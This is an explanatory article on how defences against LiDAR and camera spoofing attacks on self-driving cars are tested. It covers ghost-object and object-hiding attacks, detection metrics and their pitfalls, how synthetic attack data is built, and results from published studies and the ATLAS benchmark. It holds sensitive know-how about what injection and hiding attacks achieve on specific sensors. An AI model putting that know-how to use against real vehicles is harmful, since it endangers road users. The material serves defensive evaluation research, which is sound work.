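# Measuring how well defences detect sensor attacks on self-driving cars

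## Sensor attacks, defences and the four possible outcomes of a test

A self-driving car detects its surroundings with sensors, chiefly cameras, radar and LiDAR (light detection and ranging), which measures distance with laser pulses. An attacker on or beside the road can use a laser, a mirror or a projected pattern to make the car's software report an obstacle on an empty road or miss a real one. Researchers have developed defences that flag or remove data or objects they classify as coming from an attack. They usually evaluate a defence by the share of attacks it catches and the share of ordinary data on which it raises a false alarm. Both numbers depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test. Most published tests concern LiDAR.

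### From laser pulses to boxes

A LiDAR fires short pulses of infrared light and times their echoes from surrounding surfaces. The light travels out and back, so the distance to a surface is d = c × Δt / 2, where c is the speed of light and Δt is the delay. An echo that arrives after 100 nanoseconds comes from a surface 15 metres away. The common roof-mounted type has a spinning column of 16 to 128 lasers, which often turns ten times a second. Each echo is recorded as a return, a point with three coordinates and the echo's strength. The returns from one full turn make up the point cloud for one frame.

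Beams spread out, so the cloud thins with distance. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) counted the returns from objects in KITTI, a public set of recordings from real driving in Karlsruhe. Cars averaged 2,040 returns at 5 to 10 metres, 208 at 20 to 25 metres and 36 at 45 to 50 metres. Pedestrians averaged 455, 62 and 16 at the same distances. Objects also block the beams. A car half hidden behind a van produces few returns, and the ground behind any solid object produces none, which leaves an empty patch in the cloud called a shadow.

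The object detector is the model that finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in this cloud. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) describe the steps in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. Apollo first discards points that its map places off the road. It divides the remaining points within 60 metres into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and computes eight features for each cell, such as the number of points and the greatest height. A neural network then estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. Apollo keeps cells with a probability above 0.5, joins them into clusters, drops low-confidence clusters and draws a box around each of the rest. A tracker links boxes across frames to obtain speeds, a prediction module extrapolates where each object will go, and the planner decides whether to stop, yield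 or change lane. Other object detectors process the points differently but also output boxes.

Testers score an object detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. They usually divide the volume that two boxes share by the total volume the two cover together, and in the KITTI benchmark a car counts as found only if this ratio is more than 70%. The object detector's false positives are boxes that match no real object, and its false negatives are real objects with no matching box. Both kinds of error occur every day, even without an attacker.

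### Ghost objects and hidden objects

Attacks on this chain mainly aim to create ghost objects or hide real ones. A ghost object is one that the object detector reports because of an attack, though nothing is there, and the car may brake hard for it. A hidden object is a real one that the object detector misses because of an attack, and the car may hit it. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) ranks hiding as more dangerous because it is more likely to lead to a fatal collision.

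An attacker with a laser can add false returns to a LiDAR sensor's point cloud or disturb the true echoes so that real returns vanish. Mirrors can do both without electronics. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, placed mirrors at the roadside so that the car's own beams bounced onto another surface and back. Because the LiDAR calculates positions as if beams travel in a straight line, the surface appeared behind the mirror, where nothing stood. A mirror at another angle deflected the beams away from a traffic cone, so the cone disappeared from the point cloud.

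Cameras have similar weaknesses. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made a stereo camera system, which infers depth from two images, underestimate the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger braking. Striped fences can cause the same error without an attacker, which complicates sorting test data into attacked and clean.

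Injecting false returns does not necessarily create a ghost object. When Cao, Zhou and colleagues injected points without taking the neural network into account, Apollo reported no obstacle. Once they optimised the placement, about 75% of attempts succeeded. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* why so few points can be enough. Some 60 false returns could pass for a car just ahead, where a real car would produce about 2,000. Object detectors have to accept sparse point clouds because distant and half-covered cars produce them, but the models in that study did not check whether a sparse car was actually distant or half-covered.

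The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the intended ghost object or hide the intended real one. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated LiDAR attacks, counts a ghost attempt as successful if any box overlaps the intended position by at least 70%, and a hiding attempt as successful if no box overlaps the target by that much. What attackers can physically achieve is a separate question that affects how testers build their attack data.

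### Families of defence

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks and countermeasures, sorts the countermeasures into seven groups, from sensor hardware to cooperation between vehicles. Most methods that flag or delete suspect data rely on one of four ideas.

Some defences check whether a single frame is physically consistent. CARLO, built by Sun and colleagues, measures how much of the space inside a box the laser beams crossed unhindered. Beams cannot pass through a real car, so a box that is largely free space is probably a ghost object. Shadow-Catcher looks behind the box, where a solid object should leave a shadow, and scores any returns it finds there. Other methods compare the density of points with the distance. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) applies the shadow idea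 in reverse, searching for shadows that have no reported object in front of them, a sign that something is hidden.

Other defences check consistency over time, because injected objects often don't move smoothly from frame to frame as real ones do. 3D-TC2, from *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021), compares the boxes in a new frame with the motion it predicted from earlier frames. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) checks the LiDAR points instead of the boxes. It shifts past frames forward to the present and looks for clusters that appear only in the newest frame. The hard part is distinguishing injected clusters from real objects that have just come into view, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

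Defences can also check whether sensors agree, treating an object that LiDAR detects but the camera does not as suspect. This fails against an attacker who deceives both sensors. In simulation, *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) inserted matching false evidence into camera and LiDAR data from 400 KITTI scenes and, in 85.5% of cases, fooled a model that combines the two. The check also goes wrong when sensors disagree without an attack. Yahia and colleagues give the example of a real obstacle in poor light that LiDAR detects but the camera misses, which a simple check would reject.

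The remaining family of defences cleans the sensor data before it reaches the object detector. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, remove the returns that a roadside mirror produces. They work on returns because some driving software also marks occupied space directly from the point cloud, so false returns can stop a car even when the object detector cannot classify them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) instead tries to restore a point cloud that an attacker has jammed with interfering pulses.

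CARLO, Shadow-Catcher, 3D-TC2, ADoPT and MirrorGuard all target ghost objects. Hidden objects are supposedly more dangerous but get much less attention, perhaps because they leave no bounding box for a defence to inspect.

### Four outcomes and the rates they give

To test a defence, researchers give it attack samples, which contain an attack, and benign samples, which do not. A sample may be a return, an object, a frame or a whole sequence. Most defences compute a score for each sample and flag it if the score crosses a threshold. There are four possible outcomes: the defence flags an attack, misses an attack, flags a benign sample (a false alarm) or leaves a benign sample unflagged.

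Hau and colleagues report that Shadow-Catcher flagged 94% of ghost objects and 6.9% of real ones. The table applies these rates to invented, round sample counts.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack samples | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Benign samples | 69 | 931 | 1,000 |
| Total | 163 | 937 | 1,100 |

The rates differ in what they divide by:

- The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of attack samples that the defence flags: 94 / 100 = 94%.
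- The false negative rate is the share of attack samples that it misses: 6 / 100 = 6%. It always equals 100% minus the TPR.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign samples that it flags: 69 / 1,000 = 6.9%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 94 / 163 = 58%.

Precision uses counts from both rows, so it depends on how many samples of each kind the tester included. With 10,000 benign samples instead of 1,000, the same defence would raise 690 false alarms and its precision would drop to 94 / 784, or 12%, while its TPR and FPR would not change. Plain accuracy, the share of all samples judged correctly, has a similar flaw. A defence that never flagged anything would have 91% accuracy on the samples in the table above.

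This makes some published figures hard to compare. Sun and colleagues give CARLO's recall as around 95% and its precision as at least 99.5%. The recall is a TPR, but readers can't calculate the FPR from these two figures without knowing how many real and ghost objects the test contained. Bouferroum and colleagues report enough to calculate both precision and FPR. MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the ghost vehicle's returns with a precision of 98.30%, and left 99.99% of 22.9 million other returns untouched. Wrong removals therefore make up 1.7% of the returns it removed but only about 0.01% of the other returns. Both percentages describe the same mistakes, about 2,300 returns if the rounded 99.99% is treated as exact.

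ASR needs separate handling because an attack can fail without any help from the defence. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, the object detector reports a ghost object in 20 of them, and the defence flags 10 of those 20. The ASR is then only 10%, even though the defence missed half of the ghost objects it could have caught. An undefended ASR of about 20% is realistic, since Cho and colleagues report one below 21% for a sparse form of injection.

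### Two meanings of "false positive"

The literature uses "false positive" and "false negative" for the errors of both the object detector and the defence. In Zhang, Luo and colleagues' review, Yahia and colleagues' work on mirrors and *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), a false positive is a ghost object, meaning that the object detector reports something that is not there. In *Shadow-Catcher* and *ADoPT*, it is a false alarm, meaning that the defence flags a real object or a clean frame.

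When CARLO flags a real vehicle, Sun and colleagues call the error a false negative, while Hau and colleagues would call it a false positive, and both terms can be correct. If a real car is 20 metres ahead and there is no attack, the object detector is right to draw a box around it. If the defence then flags the box, that is a false positive of the defence. If it also deletes the box, the list of objects that reaches the planner contains no car. Anyone who scores that list against the road will record a false negative of the object detector, which is the same result that a hiding attack aims for. Attackers may even cause this error on purpose by disturbing the shadow of a real object until the defence rejects the object, a danger that Hau and colleagues tested for.

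If the object detector finds a share D of real objects, and the defence wrongly deletes a share F of those, the planner receives D × (1 − F) of the real objects. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) did not test a defence, but its results can be used to estimate F for a crude version of the sensor agreement rule. The researchers ran one camera-based and one LiDAR-based object detector over the same unattacked recordings. Both found the same 52.1% of the cars, and the LiDAR model alone found another 19.6%, so D for LiDAR is 71.7%. A defence that deleted every LiDAR box without camera support would wrongly delete 19.6 / 71.7, or 27%, of the cars found, and the share of cars missing from the planner's list would rise from 28% to 48%. Those figures hold for one pair of models and one matching rule, and a sensible defence would allow for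 light and distance, but they give an idea of how many real cars a careless defence could delete when there is no attack.

How much a mistaken deletion matters depends on which object is deleted. Sun and colleagues checked CARLO's mistaken flags by hand and found only vehicles at least 40 metres away, too far to affect the car's immediate driving. Hau and colleagues trace Shadow-Catcher's false alarms to real objects with a larger object behind them, whose returns fall into the first object's shadow. They argue that the harm is limited because the defence still accepts the object behind. That argument is weaker if the first object is a pedestrian and the second a lorry several metres further on, because the car would then brake for the lorry rather than the pedestrian.

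Deleting flagged objects sometimes corrects a detector's ordinary mistakes. In Sun and colleagues' tests, one object detector mistook a flower bed for a vehicle. CARLO removed some errors of this kind, which raised the detector's average precision (a summary score for its boxes) slightly above its original level. Under the definitions above, flagging the flower bed is still a false alarm because no attack took place.

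For a defence's false positive to become a false negative for the object detector, the defence must also delete something. If the defence only marks a frame as suspicious, the boxes remain, and the harm from a false alarm depends on how the car responds. A defence against hidden objects can instead add a false positive to the list of objects. This happens when it infers an obstacle from an empty patch of road that has an innocent cause, and the car treats that obstacle as real and brakes unnecessarily.

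## What is counted: returns, objects, frames or whole attacks

A detection rate is a fraction, and testers choose both what to count and what to divide by. Suppose an attacker tries to place a ghost object ahead of a car in 30 consecutive frames. The object detector reports the ghost in 20 of them, and the defence flags it in 15 of those 20. The defence has caught 15 / 30 = 50% of the attempts and 15 / 20 = 75% of the attempts that fooled the object detector. If all 30 frames count as one attack, it has caught 100% of attacks, because it flagged at least one frame. An abstract could correctly give any of these three figures as "the detection rate".

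The gap between 50% and 75% comes from the ten frames without a ghost. A defence that inspects the object detector's boxes had no ghost to inspect in those frames, so it seems unfair to count them as misses. A defence that inspects the returns themselves could have flagged all 30. Testers can also divide by the number of attempts that the defence examined. If it only judges objects within a certain distance, and 16 of the 20 ghosts were that close, its detection rate rises to 15 / 16 = 94%.

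The same abbreviation can refer to metrics with different denominators. In the work on 3D-TC2, DSR stands for "detection success rate" and is measured over only the ghosts that fooled the object detector. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026), which concerns cars that share sensor data, DSR stands for "defense success rate" and is measured over all incoming attacks. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) describes the same problem in research on attacks, where success metrics differ so much between papers that their results can't be compared.

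### Returns, objects and frames

A defence that cleans the point cloud classifies every return, so counting returns gives testers millions of samples from a few minutes of driving. But a near object then counts for far more than a distant one. Suppose mirrors produce one near ghost of 2,040 returns and ten distant ghosts of 36 each (the KITTI averages for near and distant cars), and the defence removes only the near ghost. It has removed 85% of the false returns (2,040 of 2,400) but only one of the eleven ghosts. Bouferroum and colleagues pool MirrorGuard's recall over returns, so scans with a dense ghost count for more than scans with a sparse one.

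Removing most of a ghost's returns may not make the ghost disappear. Removing 96% of 2,040 returns leaves about 80, and in Sun and colleagues' tests, attacks with slightly more than 60 well-placed returns fooled all three object detectors more than 80% of the time.

Counting objects suits defences that accept or reject boxes, but the result then depends on where the boxes come from. Hau and colleagues inserted ghosts into 600 KITTI scenes, 200 each for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They took Shadow-Catcher's boxes from KITTI's human labels and their own record of where they had put the ghosts, rather than from an object detector. The 94% TPR is therefore a share of all inserted ghosts, including any that an object detector would not have detected, and the boxes were as accurate as the labels. On the road, an object detector draws the boxes and places some of them badly, and a test with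 labelled boxes can't reveal the errors this causes. Sun and colleagues found that ghosts got past CARLO because the boxes fitted them poorly, which made the ghosts' free space look more like a real car's.

Frames usually contain several objects, so a modest FPR per object can become a large one per frame. Hau and colleagues checked 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found 607 objects, about five per scene. If a defence has an independent 6.9% chance of wrongly flagging each real object, it raises at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.931⁵ = 30% of frames with five objects. Real errors probably cluster in crowded scenes, which would lower this figure somewhat but leave it far above 6.9%.

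False alarms can also raise the TPR when the frame is the unit. An attacked frame counts as detected even if the defence flagged a real van and missed the ghost. A defence that spotted half of the ghosts and raised false alarms in 30% of frames would flag 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65% of the attacked frames.

A frame average also leaves out the order of the frames. Over 30 frames, a ghost that flickers on and off every other frame has the same rate as one that appears for 15 frames in a row and then vanishes, but the car is much more likely to brake for the second. For this reason, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), a study of attacks on camera-based driving models, reports the longest unbroken run of successful frames as well as the share of successful frames. Software that compares successive frames might filter out short runs.

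### Whole attacks

For the people in the car, the whole attack is probably the most relevant unit, because they care whether the defence responded before the car braked unnecessarily or hit something. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes one such measure, the collision rate, which is the share of trials that end in a crash. The survey's example has ten trials, which give only a rough estimate. Even if none of them ended in a crash, the true collision rate could be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

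Counting whole attacks also makes detection very easy, since one flagged frame is enough. A defence that ignores the sensor data and flags 5% of frames at random has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% chance of flagging at least one frame of a 30-frame attack.

Researchers who look for anomalies in time series, such as faults in spacecraft telemetry, had this problem on a large scale. For years they used a scoring rule called point adjustment, under which a method that flags any single moment in an anomalous segment is counted as detecting the whole segment. Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could match the best published methods under this rule, as Lyu (2026) recounts in *Did We Actually Fix It?*. Lyu reproduced the effect on synthetic data, where random scores reached an F1 (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of about 0.9. Their F1 fell to 0.28 and 0.18 under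 two stricter versions of the rule, which count a segment as detected only if the method flags a minimum share of it.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) reports that point adjustment was originally justified on the grounds that a human operator who sees one alarm can examine the whole segment. A car has no operator to review the last three seconds. The same review describes a variant that suits driving better, in which a detection counts only if it comes within the first k time steps. In the 30-frame example, at ten frames a second, a first flag in frame 12 comes more than a second after the attack began. With k = 5, the attack counts as missed.

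Testers who count whole attacks should also divide their benign data into sequences as long as the attacks. The random defence detects 79% of attacks, but it also flags 79% of benign 30-frame sequences, so its detection rate is worthless. The defence would look respectable if testers compared that detection rate with its 5% false positive rate per frame.

### The 98% detection rate of 3D-TC2

3D-TC2 illustrates these choices well because its developers published the counts behind most of their percentages. It uses MotionNet, a neural network that predicts a top-down map of the current frame from the 20 preceding frames. MotionNet divides the map into small cells and labels each as vehicle, bike, pedestrian, other or background. 3D-TC2 then takes each box that the object detector draws in the current frame, flattens it onto the map and counts the labels of the cells inside. If the most common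 label differs from the class that the object detector assigned, 3D-TC2 flags the object. A real car that has been approaching for two seconds should lie over cells labelled as vehicle, while a ghost that appears in a single frame should lie mostly over background because it was absent from the earlier frames.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* tests a defence called 3D-TC2 on ten scenes of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The researchers attacked 362 key frames (frames sampled twice a second), placing one ghost about 8 metres ahead of the car in each and leaving the preceding frames clean. They did this with ghost cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and with two object detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. Their attack success rate is the number of ghosts that the object detector reported divided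 by 362. Their detection success rate is the number of ghosts that 3D-TC2 flagged divided by the number that the object detector reported.

| Ghost | Object detector | Reported, of 362 | Flagged by 3D-TC2 | Detection success | Left unflagged, share of 362 | "Recall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | PointPillars | 353 | 348 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 91.8% |
| Car | SECOND | 349 | 343 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 92.2% |
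| Pedestrian | PointPillars | 325 | 185 | 56.9% | 38.7% | 76.9% |
| Pedestrian | SECOND | 158 | 75 | 47.5% | 22.9% | 77.1% |
| Cyclist | PointPillars | 341 | 324 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 97.2% |
| Cyclist | SECOND | 343 | 157 | 45.8% | 51.4% | 93.8% |

The 98% in the paper's abstract is the detection success rate for cars. Each attack in this test consists of one ghost in one frame, so a rate per ghost is also a rate per attack. The result doesn't carry over to an attack that lasts several seconds, because the ghost then becomes part of the history that MotionNet uses. The researchers leave such attacks to future work. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because all 362 frames come from ten short scenes and many show nearly the same street.

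The abstract reports "a recall of 91%" alongside the 98%, which is confusing because recall normally means the TPR, and the 98% is already a TPR. The paper gives no formula for recall but describes it as a measure of how well the defence identifies both spoofed and genuine objects. This is not the usual recall, since 3D-TC2 flagged 45.8% of the cyclist ghosts on SECOND but has a recall of 93.8% for them.

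"Recall" covers real objects in some way, but it is not clear how, and 100% minus 91% is not a false positive rate. Recall can't be the average of the share of ghosts flagged and the share of real objects passed, because the second share would have to be 142% for those cyclists. Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts on all objects, ghost and real, doesn't seem to fit either. The car and cyclist tests used the same frames, so presumably the same real objects, yet on SECOND, 3D-TC2 has higher recall for cyclists despite missing 186 cyclist ghosts and only 6 car ghosts. Counting only real cyclists alongside the cyclist ghosts doesn't help, because SECOND would have to have found more than 2,600 real cyclists in 362 frames.

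Before testing any attacks, the researchers also measured how often MotionNet's labels agreed with the object detectors on clean data. Within 8 metres, MotionNet labelled 84.5% of the cells inside PointPillars' vehicle boxes as vehicle, but only 1.2% of the cells inside PointPillars' cyclist boxes as bike. Since 3D-TC2 flags a box when the most common label doesn't match the box's class, it would presumably flag almost every real cyclist at that distance. The 95.0% detection success for cyclist ghosts on PointPillars is therefore much less impressive than it looks.

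Cho and colleagues later reported a per-frame false positive rate for 3D-TC2. In their comparison with ADoPT, 3D-TC2 flagged 20.7% of benign frames with PointPillars and 19.6% with SECOND. They obtained the attacked data from 3D-TC2's developers and defined the true positive rate (TPR) as the share of attacked frames that a defence recognises. But their TPRs for 3D-TC2 on these data match its published detection success rates to the first decimal, and those rates exclude frames in which no ghost appeared. For pedestrians on SECOND they list 47.5%, but 3D-TC2 recognised 75 of all 362 attacked frames, or 21%. ADoPT needs no object detector, so it has no such frames to exclude. Its TPR of 95.2% is higher than either figure, but its lead is larger when all attacked frames are counted.

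### Attack success rate after a defence

Some researchers report how far a defence lowers the ASR instead of reporting a detection rate. If the defence deletes every ghost it flags, then

ASR with defence = ASR without defence × (1 − share of reported ghosts that the defence flags).

The first factor depends on the object detector and the number of false returns, not on the defence. In the pedestrian rows of the table, 3D-TC2 flagged 56.9% of the ghosts reported by PointPillars and 47.5% of those reported by SECOND. It still left more ghosts with PointPillars, 140 against 83, because SECOND had reported fewer than half of the pedestrian ghosts before the defence ran. The final ASRs alone, 38.7% with PointPillars and 22.9% with SECOND, would make 3D-TC2 look more effective with SECOND.

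The 3D-TC2 paper mixes these measures when it compares its 98% with detection rates of 94.5% for CARLO and 94% for Shadow-Catcher. The 94.5% seems to be 100% minus the 5.5% mean attack success rate (ASR) that Sun and colleagues measured with CARLO in place, and so to include attempts that never produced a ghost. They put the mean ASR without CARLO at about 80%, so CARLO stopped roughly (80 − 5.5) / 80 = 93% of the ghosts that would otherwise have appeared. The 94.5% and 93% are close because the attack usually succeeded without a defence. Against pedestrian ghosts on SECOND, a defence that never flagged anything would have a "detection rate" of 56% by the same method.

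The attack success rate (ASR) with a defence in place is still useful, since it gives the share of attempts that end with a ghost object in the planner's list. But readers also need the ASR without the defence, for the same attack and object detector, to see how much the defence lowered it.

Hidden objects are also harder to count because object detectors miss some real objects without any attack, and the ATLAS criterion of Zhang and colleagues counts these misses as successes for the attacker. In Cao, Jaber and colleagues' recordings, the LiDAR object detector missed 28% of cars without an attack, so an attacker who did nothing would have had an ASR of 28%. *ReasonBreak* (2026) deals with a similar problem in closed-loop tests, in which the car's decisions change what its sensors see next. Simulated cars stray from the reference route even when nobody attacks them, so the researchers subtract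 the deviation in the unattacked run. For hidden objects, testers could divide by the number of objects that the detector finds without an attack. If the detector misses 28% of cars without an attack and 64% under attack, the attacker has hidden (64 − 28) / (100 − 28) = 50% of the cars that it would otherwise have detected.

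## Building the attack data

Most researchers can't fire lasers at a moving car often enough to fill a test set, so they usually edit attacks into ordinary driving recordings. The editing affects the detection rate because a fake object with too few lidar returns, or with returns where the sensor could never record one, contains errors that a defence can detect but a real attack might not produce.

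### Pasting a ghost into a frame

Sun and colleagues used a typical method to make the ghosts for their tests. They copied 100 sets of up to 200 returns from half-hidden cars in KITTI. They made another 100 sets by simulating laser beams that hit a computer model of a car, and these fooled the object detectors about as often. To turn a set into an attack sample, they

1. moved it to a spot 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car,
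2. shifted each point to the nearest direction in which the sensor fires a beam,
3. dropped points until the set was within the attacker's limits (at most 200 points in a sector 10° wide), and
4. merged the remaining points with the frame's own returns.

Step 1 rotates the set around the sensor by an angle θ and shifts it along its line of sight by a distance τ. A point at (x, y) moves to

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ + τ cos(θ + α)
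y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ + τ sin(θ + α)

where α is the object's original direction. Height and echo strength stay the same, so a car copied from far away keeps the echo strengths of a distant car.

Step 4 has to remove real returns as well as add false ones. Many LiDARs record only one return per pulse, so when they record a false echo, they lose the true return from the road or wall behind it. If testers only add points, some beams end up with two returns, one on the ghost and one behind it. CARLO would count those beams as free space, and Shadow-Catcher would find returns in the ghost's shadow. Both defences would be detecting the editing rather than the attack, and their TPR would be too high.

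Cao and colleagues recorded false returns indoors and added them to drives from Sunnyvale, California. Their merging formula sums the real and false points in each grid cell but doesn't delete the real points behind the ghost. This shortcut probably mattered little for testing whether Apollo would report a ghost, because 60 false returns block few beams. It would matter much more in a test of a shadow-based defence against a ghost of 1,000 returns.

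Which echo the sensor records also depends on its settings. Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks*, simulated an attack that hides a car by moving its returns one to three metres further away. The attack assumes that the sensor keeps the strongest echo. If the tester's software always keeps the nearest one, it will keep the car's real echoes and discard the false ones behind them, so the attack will fail in the test even if it would work on the road.

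Step 2 is necessary because a LiDAR fires only in certain directions. Two returns 10 cm apart on a car 40 metres away are 0.14° apart as seen from the sensor. If a tester moves the car's points to 6 metres, the same two returns are almost 1° apart, and many of the points lie between beams. A defence could detect such a ghost by checking angles alone, but that check wouldn't work against a real attack, whose false returns always lie along a beam.

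The same mistake can weaken the attack. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* criticises an earlier study for modelling the attacker's inaccuracy as random shifts forwards, sideways and upwards, when a false return can only move along its beam. It measured errors of about 10 cm within a frame and 35 cm between frames, and found that the earlier model generally made attacks look less successful than a model built on these measurements.

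### The limit of 200 false returns

The limit in step 3 reflects the researchers' equipment at the time, and it soon became outdated. In 2017, Shin and colleagues could add only 10 false returns to a frame. Cao and colleagues used better equipment to add about 100, 60 of them reliably, and Sun and colleagues reached 200 a year later. Other researchers, including those who built Shadow-Catcher, then adopted 200 as a standard assumption. All these measurements used the same sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. In 2023, *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* reported more than 6,000 false returns on it, spread over more than 80°.

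A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead produces about 2,000 returns across 15°. A ghost of 200 returns therefore lets about nine in ten of the beams pass through, and CARLO and Shadow-Catcher look for this gap. An attacker who can place 2,000 returns accurately can fill it. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* concludes that the assumption behind both defences no longer holds. This conclusion is based on what attackers can inject, not on a new detection rate for either defence, but it means that the published rates apply only to sparse ghosts. Suppose a defence catches 95% of sparse ghosts and 20% of dense ones. Its TPR is 95% on attack data built under the old limit and 57.5% if half of the ghosts are dense, with no change to the defence or its FPR.

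Even under the old limit, a ghost has noticeably fewer returns than a real car only when it is close. Cars 20 to 25 metres away in KITTI average 208 returns, about the same as a 200-return ghost at that distance. Sun and colleagues placed all their ghosts at 5 to 8 metres, where the shortage is most obvious. Their detection rate may not hold at 20 metres, though a ghost there would also be less likely to trigger an emergency stop.

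The limit also comes from tests on a VLP-16, which has 16 lasers, while the LiDAR that recorded KITTI has 64. Cao and colleagues note that their equipment could not cover more vertical angles on a 64-laser sensor than on a 16-laser one. A tester who spreads 200 false returns over all 64 lines may therefore create a ghost that this equipment could not produce.

### Newer sensors and moving cars

The attacker's gains on the VLP-16 do not carry over to most other sensors. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* tried to inject false returns into seven LiDARs, and only on the VLP-16 could an attacker draw a chosen shape. Many newer sensors randomly vary the timing of their pulses, which scatters false returns along the beams. The Livox Horizon accepted 19,182 false returns, but they formed no useful pattern. The Hesai XT32, which accepted only 113, uses pulse fingerprinting. It sends pulses in pairs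 with a varying gap and rejects echoes with the wrong gap.

When the researchers added the measured scatter to synthetic ghosts, the average ASR against five object detectors fell from 80–100% to 16–34%. The detectors' training data affected the results as much as the sensor did. PointPillars detected 30% of the scattered ghosts when trained on KITTI, 16% on Waymo and 100% on nuScenes. The nuScenes version could detect a car from 10 randomly chosen returns, so scatter hardly affected it.

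Newer sensors' protection against hiding attacks did not last. In the 2023 measurements, an attacker could remove only about 2% of the XT32's returns, and simulated cars with this sensor never hit the vehicle the attacker tried to hide. Two years later, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues removed 96% of the XT32's returns within a sector 20° wide and 16° high (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). In an outdoor test, they hid a real car 12 metres away with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. Attack data based on the 2023 figures would have treated the XT32 as nearly immune to hiding attacks.

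Sato and colleagues also tested attacks on moving cars. From the roadside, they tried to hide a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane as a car with a Livox Horizon lidar approached at up to 60 km/h. In earlier physical tests, the attacker was at most 15 metres away and the target moved at no more than 5 km/h, unless it was driving alongside the attacker. At 60 km/h, the pedestrian went undetected in 96% to 100% of measurements between 20 and 70 metres, and in 85% at closer range. Not all of the misses were due to the attack, since the object detector missed the pedestrian 24% of the time at 60 to 70 metres even when there was no attack. The percentages come from only four runs at each speed.

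Attacks can work less well at driving speed than in the laboratory. Against the Hesai AT128, which also uses fingerprinting, the attack removed all returns from a 20° sector indoors. On the road at 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian every time at distances down to 40 metres but only half the time at 20 metres, mainly because the attack device sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's pulses.

The same researchers also created ghosts by injecting at least 1,000 false returns at 60 km/h, using a method that works only on older sensors. That is five times the old limit but half the number a nearby car produces. A test with 200 returns is therefore too easy for a defence on an older sensor. A test with 2,000 well-placed returns goes beyond what these driving trials demonstrated.

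### ATLAS

Zhang and colleagues used many of these measurements to build ATLAS, released in June 2026. They used it to test object detectors rather than defences that raise alarms. But ATLAS records where each ghost is, so developers of defences could use it too.

ATLAS starts from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each in the Waymo Open Dataset and edits them in twelve ways, of which six add ghosts and six hide vehicles. This gives more than 460,000 point clouds but far fewer different scenes, because every variant uses the same 39,000 or so frames. Within each drive, blocks of 32 clean frames alternate with blocks of 32 attacked frames, and each block lasts 3.2 seconds. Each drive has room for three attacks, which gives about 585 per variant.

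The ghosts are recorded returns from real vehicles, with echo strengths adjusted to the new distance. Each has 100 to 200 returns in the easy variants, 300 to 500 in the medium ones and 500 to 1,000 in the hard ones. In half of the variants, the ghost stays 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car for the whole block, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the others, the ghost stays at one spot on the road, and the car approaches until it is 15 to 20 metres away in the last frame.

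To decide which returns to keep, the software divides the sensor's view into 2,651 horizontal directions and 64 beams. If a false return is the nearest on its beam, it replaces the real ones, but in 1% of cases the software keeps the nearest real return behind it as a second echo. If the false return lies behind every real return, the software deletes it.

In the hiding variants, the software follows a real vehicle and deletes returns in a sector 10° to 60° wide around it. It deletes the share that Sato and colleagues measured on the AT128, which is 97% to 100% for sectors up to 40° and 90% for wider ones. The attack fires in each frame with a probability measured for that distance, and the ASR excludes frames in which it does not fire.

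For each of the nine object detectors tested, the table gives the clean score (mean average precision without an attack, out of 100) and the ASR for the hard ghosts and for two hiding variants.

| Object detector | Frames used | Clean score | Ghost moving with the car | Ghost fixed to the road | Hiding, 20° (100% deleted) | Hiding, 60° (90% deleted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 10% | 32% | 100% | 77% |
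| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 12% | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 23% | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 20% | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 28% | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 29% | 45% | 94% | 59% |
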